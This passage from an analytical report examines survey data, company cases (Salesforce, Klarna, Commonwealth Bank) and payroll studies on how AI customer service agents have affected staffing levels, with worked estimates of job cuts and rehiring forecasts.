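In April 2026, Gartner (2026) reported that 31% of leaders had laid off frontline staff because of AI or planned to do so by the end of March 2027. The 31% includes plans and appears to come from the same survey as the earlier 20% figure, so the difference doesn't necessarily show a rise in layoffs. Gartner used the 31% in the announcement's headline, but a day later it released a version that instead headlined the 85% of leaders who were adding to their staff's responsibilities.

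Gartner surveyed another 275 leaders in July and August 2026. According to Gibson (2026), in *AI’s effect on customer service headcount*, 21% had cut staff because of AI, by an average of 16.7% over the previous 18 months. If every company counts equally and the other 79% cut nothing, the average cut across all of them is

0.21 × 16.7% = 3.5%

The true fall in jobs could be larger or smaller, because companies differ in size. If the companies that cut jobs employ half of all staff, the total fall is 8.4%. The rise from 20% to 21% is well within the margin of error, which is about 5 percentage points for each survey, so there is no sign that cuts became more common in those nine months.

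| | Autumn 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had cut staff because of AI | 20% | 21% |
| Layoffs | 31% had made or planned them | 20% used forced reductions |
| Gradual reductions | 63% through attrition | 45% had a hiring freeze |
| Moving staff to other roles in customer service | 75% | 71% |
| Hiring specialists to work on AI | 42% | More than half |

The second and third rows compare answers to different questions, so they do not show trends. Oddly, 63% of leaders were shrinking their frontline staff through attrition, but only 20% had cut staff because of AI. Some leaders may not have attributed the attrition to AI, and others may have only just begun shrinking their staff. A Gartner analyst told CX Dive that some companies had stopped replacing people who left, which would reduce headcount over time. The 3.5% figure may therefore exclude some cuts that were still under way.

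### Salesforce

Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, said in August 2025 that the company had reduced its support staff by 44%, from 9,000 to about 5,000, because it needed fewer people. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that the company then told journalists it had moved hundreds of employees to other work, such as sales. Salesforce gave a similar account in April 2026 and added that it had not replaced people in some other roles (Salesforce, 2026). It did not give a current headcount, and moving hundreds of employees leaves most of the reduction of 4,000 unexplained.

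A fall in the number of cases can't explain a cut of this size. Around the time of Benioff's statement, VentureBeat reported that the agent had reduced support cases by only 5%. If both figures are right and cover the same period, each remaining employee had to handle 71% more cases:

0.95 × 9,000 / 5,000 = 1.71

AI tools may have made staff faster, and the 9,000 may have included people who did not handle cases. Salesforce may also have chosen to offer less human support. Mitchell reports that a former employee called Benioff's account a lie, and that others pointed to ServiceNow, a rival that kept its headcount steady while its agents deflected 75% of queries. Deflection frees staff time, but the company chooses whether to cut jobs or use the time for other work.

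### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, launched an AI customer service agent in early 2024. By November 2025, Klarna said the agent was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, up from 700 at the start of the year, and had saved the company $60 million, according to CX Dive.

These are estimates of work, not counts of jobs lost. An earlier statement quoted by OODA Loop equated 1.3 million requests a month with the work of about 800 people. At 140 productive hours per person a month, that allows about 5 minutes per request. This is reasonable for an average request, but it overstates the saving if the agent mainly handles quick ones.

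Klarna's total workforce fell from about 5,527 in 2022 to 2,907 in 2025 through attrition and a hiring freeze, according to Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay*. CX Dive also reports layoffs. Klarna reported a 104% rise in revenue over about the same period. But the workforce figures are a poor measure of customer service staffing, because they cover every department and Klarna outsourced much of its customer service. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company still used a "few thousand" outsourced staff in May 2025, more than a year after the launch.

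That month, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given cost too much weight and that the result was "lower quality", according to Outsource Accelerator. Klarna began hiring people to work remotely on flexible schedules so that customers could always reach a person. Mitchell adds that the company had reportedly asked marketing, engineering and legal employees to answer phones.

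Many reports treated Klarna's hiring as a retreat from AI. A spokesperson called it a small test to complement the AI, according to Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work*. The long-term aim was to replace outsourced staff, so the new hires might not increase the number of people in customer service. Klarna was also giving its agent more work at the time. The most plausible explanation is that poor quality led Klarna to change who handles its exceptions, while the agent kept the routine cases.

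Fortune (2026) reported in February that Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's workforce to fall from 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced nobody, it would have only about 1,230 employees after four years, so it can hire several hundred people and still get below 2,000.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. It reversed the decision in August. The bank told Information Age that it had not adequately considered "all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised and let the staff choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave with a payment.

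Demand seems to explain the reversal. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, calls were rising, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders had to answer phones. The union also reports that managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase would last for months. This is the union's side of a dispute, but it fits the bank's admission.

The cut also looks too large for the reduction in calls the bank had claimed. Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure* puts that reduction at 2,000 calls a week. If a call takes 6 minutes and staff spend 80% of their paid time on calls, 2,000 calls need 250 paid hours, or about seven people working 35 hours each. For 2,000 calls to occupy 45 people, each call would have to take about 38 minutes. The bank may have had other reasons for the cut, but the bot's effect on calls was not enough to justify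 it.

The 45 jobs were about 2% of the bank's 2,400 contact centre staff, and the reversal did not end job cuts elsewhere in the bank. By September 2026 the union had counted more than 1,000 job cuts that year, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts* (2026). Most of the rounds of cuts the article describes were in technology, so they are weak evidence about call centres. The bank said more than 500 of the people affected had moved to other roles.

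Offshoring makes the effect of AI harder to isolate. The union accused the bank of advertising similar technology jobs in India, which the bank denied. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that the heads of Australia's four largest banks faced questions in parliament in November about both AI and offshore job cuts.

### Why is the average cut so small?

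Low coverage is probably the main reason. On the refund desk, where agents start every case, they reduce the seats needed by 45%. If they started only 37% of cases and saved at the same rate, the desk would need 16.7% fewer seats, which matches the average among companies that cut. For a saving of 3.5%, agents would need to start only about 8% of cases. That share is plausible, since Taobao's agent was eligible for 5.8% of chats. Gartner's announcements don't include coverage figures, so this explanation is an inference.

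Harder remaining cases explain less, because they reduce the refund desk's saving only from 68% to 45%, which is still far above 3.5%. An 11% rise in case volume would completely hide a 10% saving, but it would take an 82% rise to hide the refund desk's 45%, and few departments are likely to have grown that fast in 18 months.

Slow adoption matters too, but many companies that use AI have not cut staff. Outsource Accelerator's *AI not replacing customer service jobs* reports that 74% of organisations in the autumn 2025 survey had used AI for at least one purpose in customer service. That purpose could be summarising calls for staff, so the share with agents that complete cases was probably much lower.

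Attrition can shrink a department within months. If half of the staff leave each year, as in many call centres, a complete hiring freeze cuts the department by a sixth in a little over three months. At Klarna's attrition rate of 20% a year, the same reduction takes about ten months. Since 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, the small average cut suggests that many freezes were recent or partial, or that departments still needed most of their people.

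New jobs replace some of the old ones. More than half of the leaders in the latest survey had hired specialists to support AI, and the earlier survey gives examples such as designers of automated conversations and automation analysts. That figure is a share of companies, so it doesn't measure how many jobs were added. On the refund desk, three people maintain agents that remove 56 seats, so specialist jobs alone would offset little of the loss.

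New work for existing staff may be a more important offset. In the autumn 2025 survey, 85% of leaders were adding tasks to frontline jobs, which uses up time that AI agents save. In the latest survey, 39% were moving staff to other parts of the business. Those moves reduce customer service headcount but not the company's total, and they save money only if the company would otherwise have hired someone else for the work.

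*AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the leaders surveyed in summer 2026 had achieved the return they expected from AI. The other 96% didn't necessarily lose money, because the figure depends on what they expected.

### What payroll records show

Surveys rely on managers to judge which cuts AI caused. Payroll records avoid that problem, but researchers have to separate AI's effect on hiring from the effects of everything else.

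In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Hiring freezes would produce this pattern, since they affect people looking for a first job before anyone already employed. The pattern also fits the idea that agents take the simple cases that new staff learn on. But many companies, especially in technology, were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which may account for part of the fall.

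Humlum and Vestergaard found in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) that AI chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including customer support and office clerks, to official records of pay and hours. Their estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%.

Both results can be true, because employment can fall among young workers without showing up in an average across all ages. Both studies mostly cover the years before companies widely used agents to complete cases, and the Danish one measured workers' use of chatbots. They are therefore better evidence of how cuts begin than of how large the cuts will become. There is even less evidence for back-office work, since Gartner's surveys cover only customer service.

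### Will companies rehire?

Gartner (2026) predicted in February that by 2027, half of the companies that attributed job cuts to AI would rehire staff for similar work under different titles. Its analysts argued that AI was not mature enough to replace staff fully, and that wider economic conditions as well as automation had influenced most of the recent cuts.

Some evidence has since come from the summer 2026 survey, in which 7% of leaders had rehired people after earlier reductions and 11% planned to do so within 18 months. If all of the 7% had cut staff because of AI, they make up a third of the 21% who made such cuts. The forecast would come true if half of that group rehired, or 10.5% of all the leaders surveyed, which could easily happen. But some of the rehiring may have followed cuts that had nothing to do with AI, and some of the plans run into early 2028.

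Even if the forecast comes true, that may not mean companies have reversed their cuts. A company that cut 100 jobs and later refilled five would count as having rehired. Where half of the staff leave each year, almost any company will hire again at some point.

A later forecast is about employees rather than companies. In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that unless companies improved their workforce planning, by 2029 they would rehire 30% of the employees they had dismissed and replaced with AI, often at a higher cost. The other 70% would not return by then.

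### Could better models soon change this?

Those who expect much larger cuts can argue that the surveys describe older agents. The latest one covers 18 months starting in early 2025, and the HiL-Bench results described earlier show how much better agents have since become at asking for missing information. An agent that asks the right question can often finish a case that would otherwise have gone to staff.

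Companies are also investing heavily in customer service agents. In June, Salesforce agreed to buy Fin, formerly Intercom, for about $3.6 billion (Salesforce, 2026). Salesforce says Fin's own model resolves more customer queries than the leading general models, but gives no figures in its announcement. More concrete evidence comes from Klarna, where the agent's estimated workload rose by 22% during 2025.

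Staffing could fall a lot if exceptions fall quickly. For example, if the refund desk's escalation rate dropped from 32% to 10% and the remaining exceptions took 15 minutes each instead of 10, the desk would need about 34 seats, including audits, compared with 125 before it used agents.

The main evidence against a rapid fall is that the escalation rate among Salesforce's customers stayed at 32% while models improved. Companies may have given their agents harder cases over the same period, however, which would weaken this evidence. Better models also won't remove decisions reserved for people or customers' requests for a person, which Klarna has promised to honour. How far staffing falls will therefore depend partly on how many cases companies choose to give their agents.
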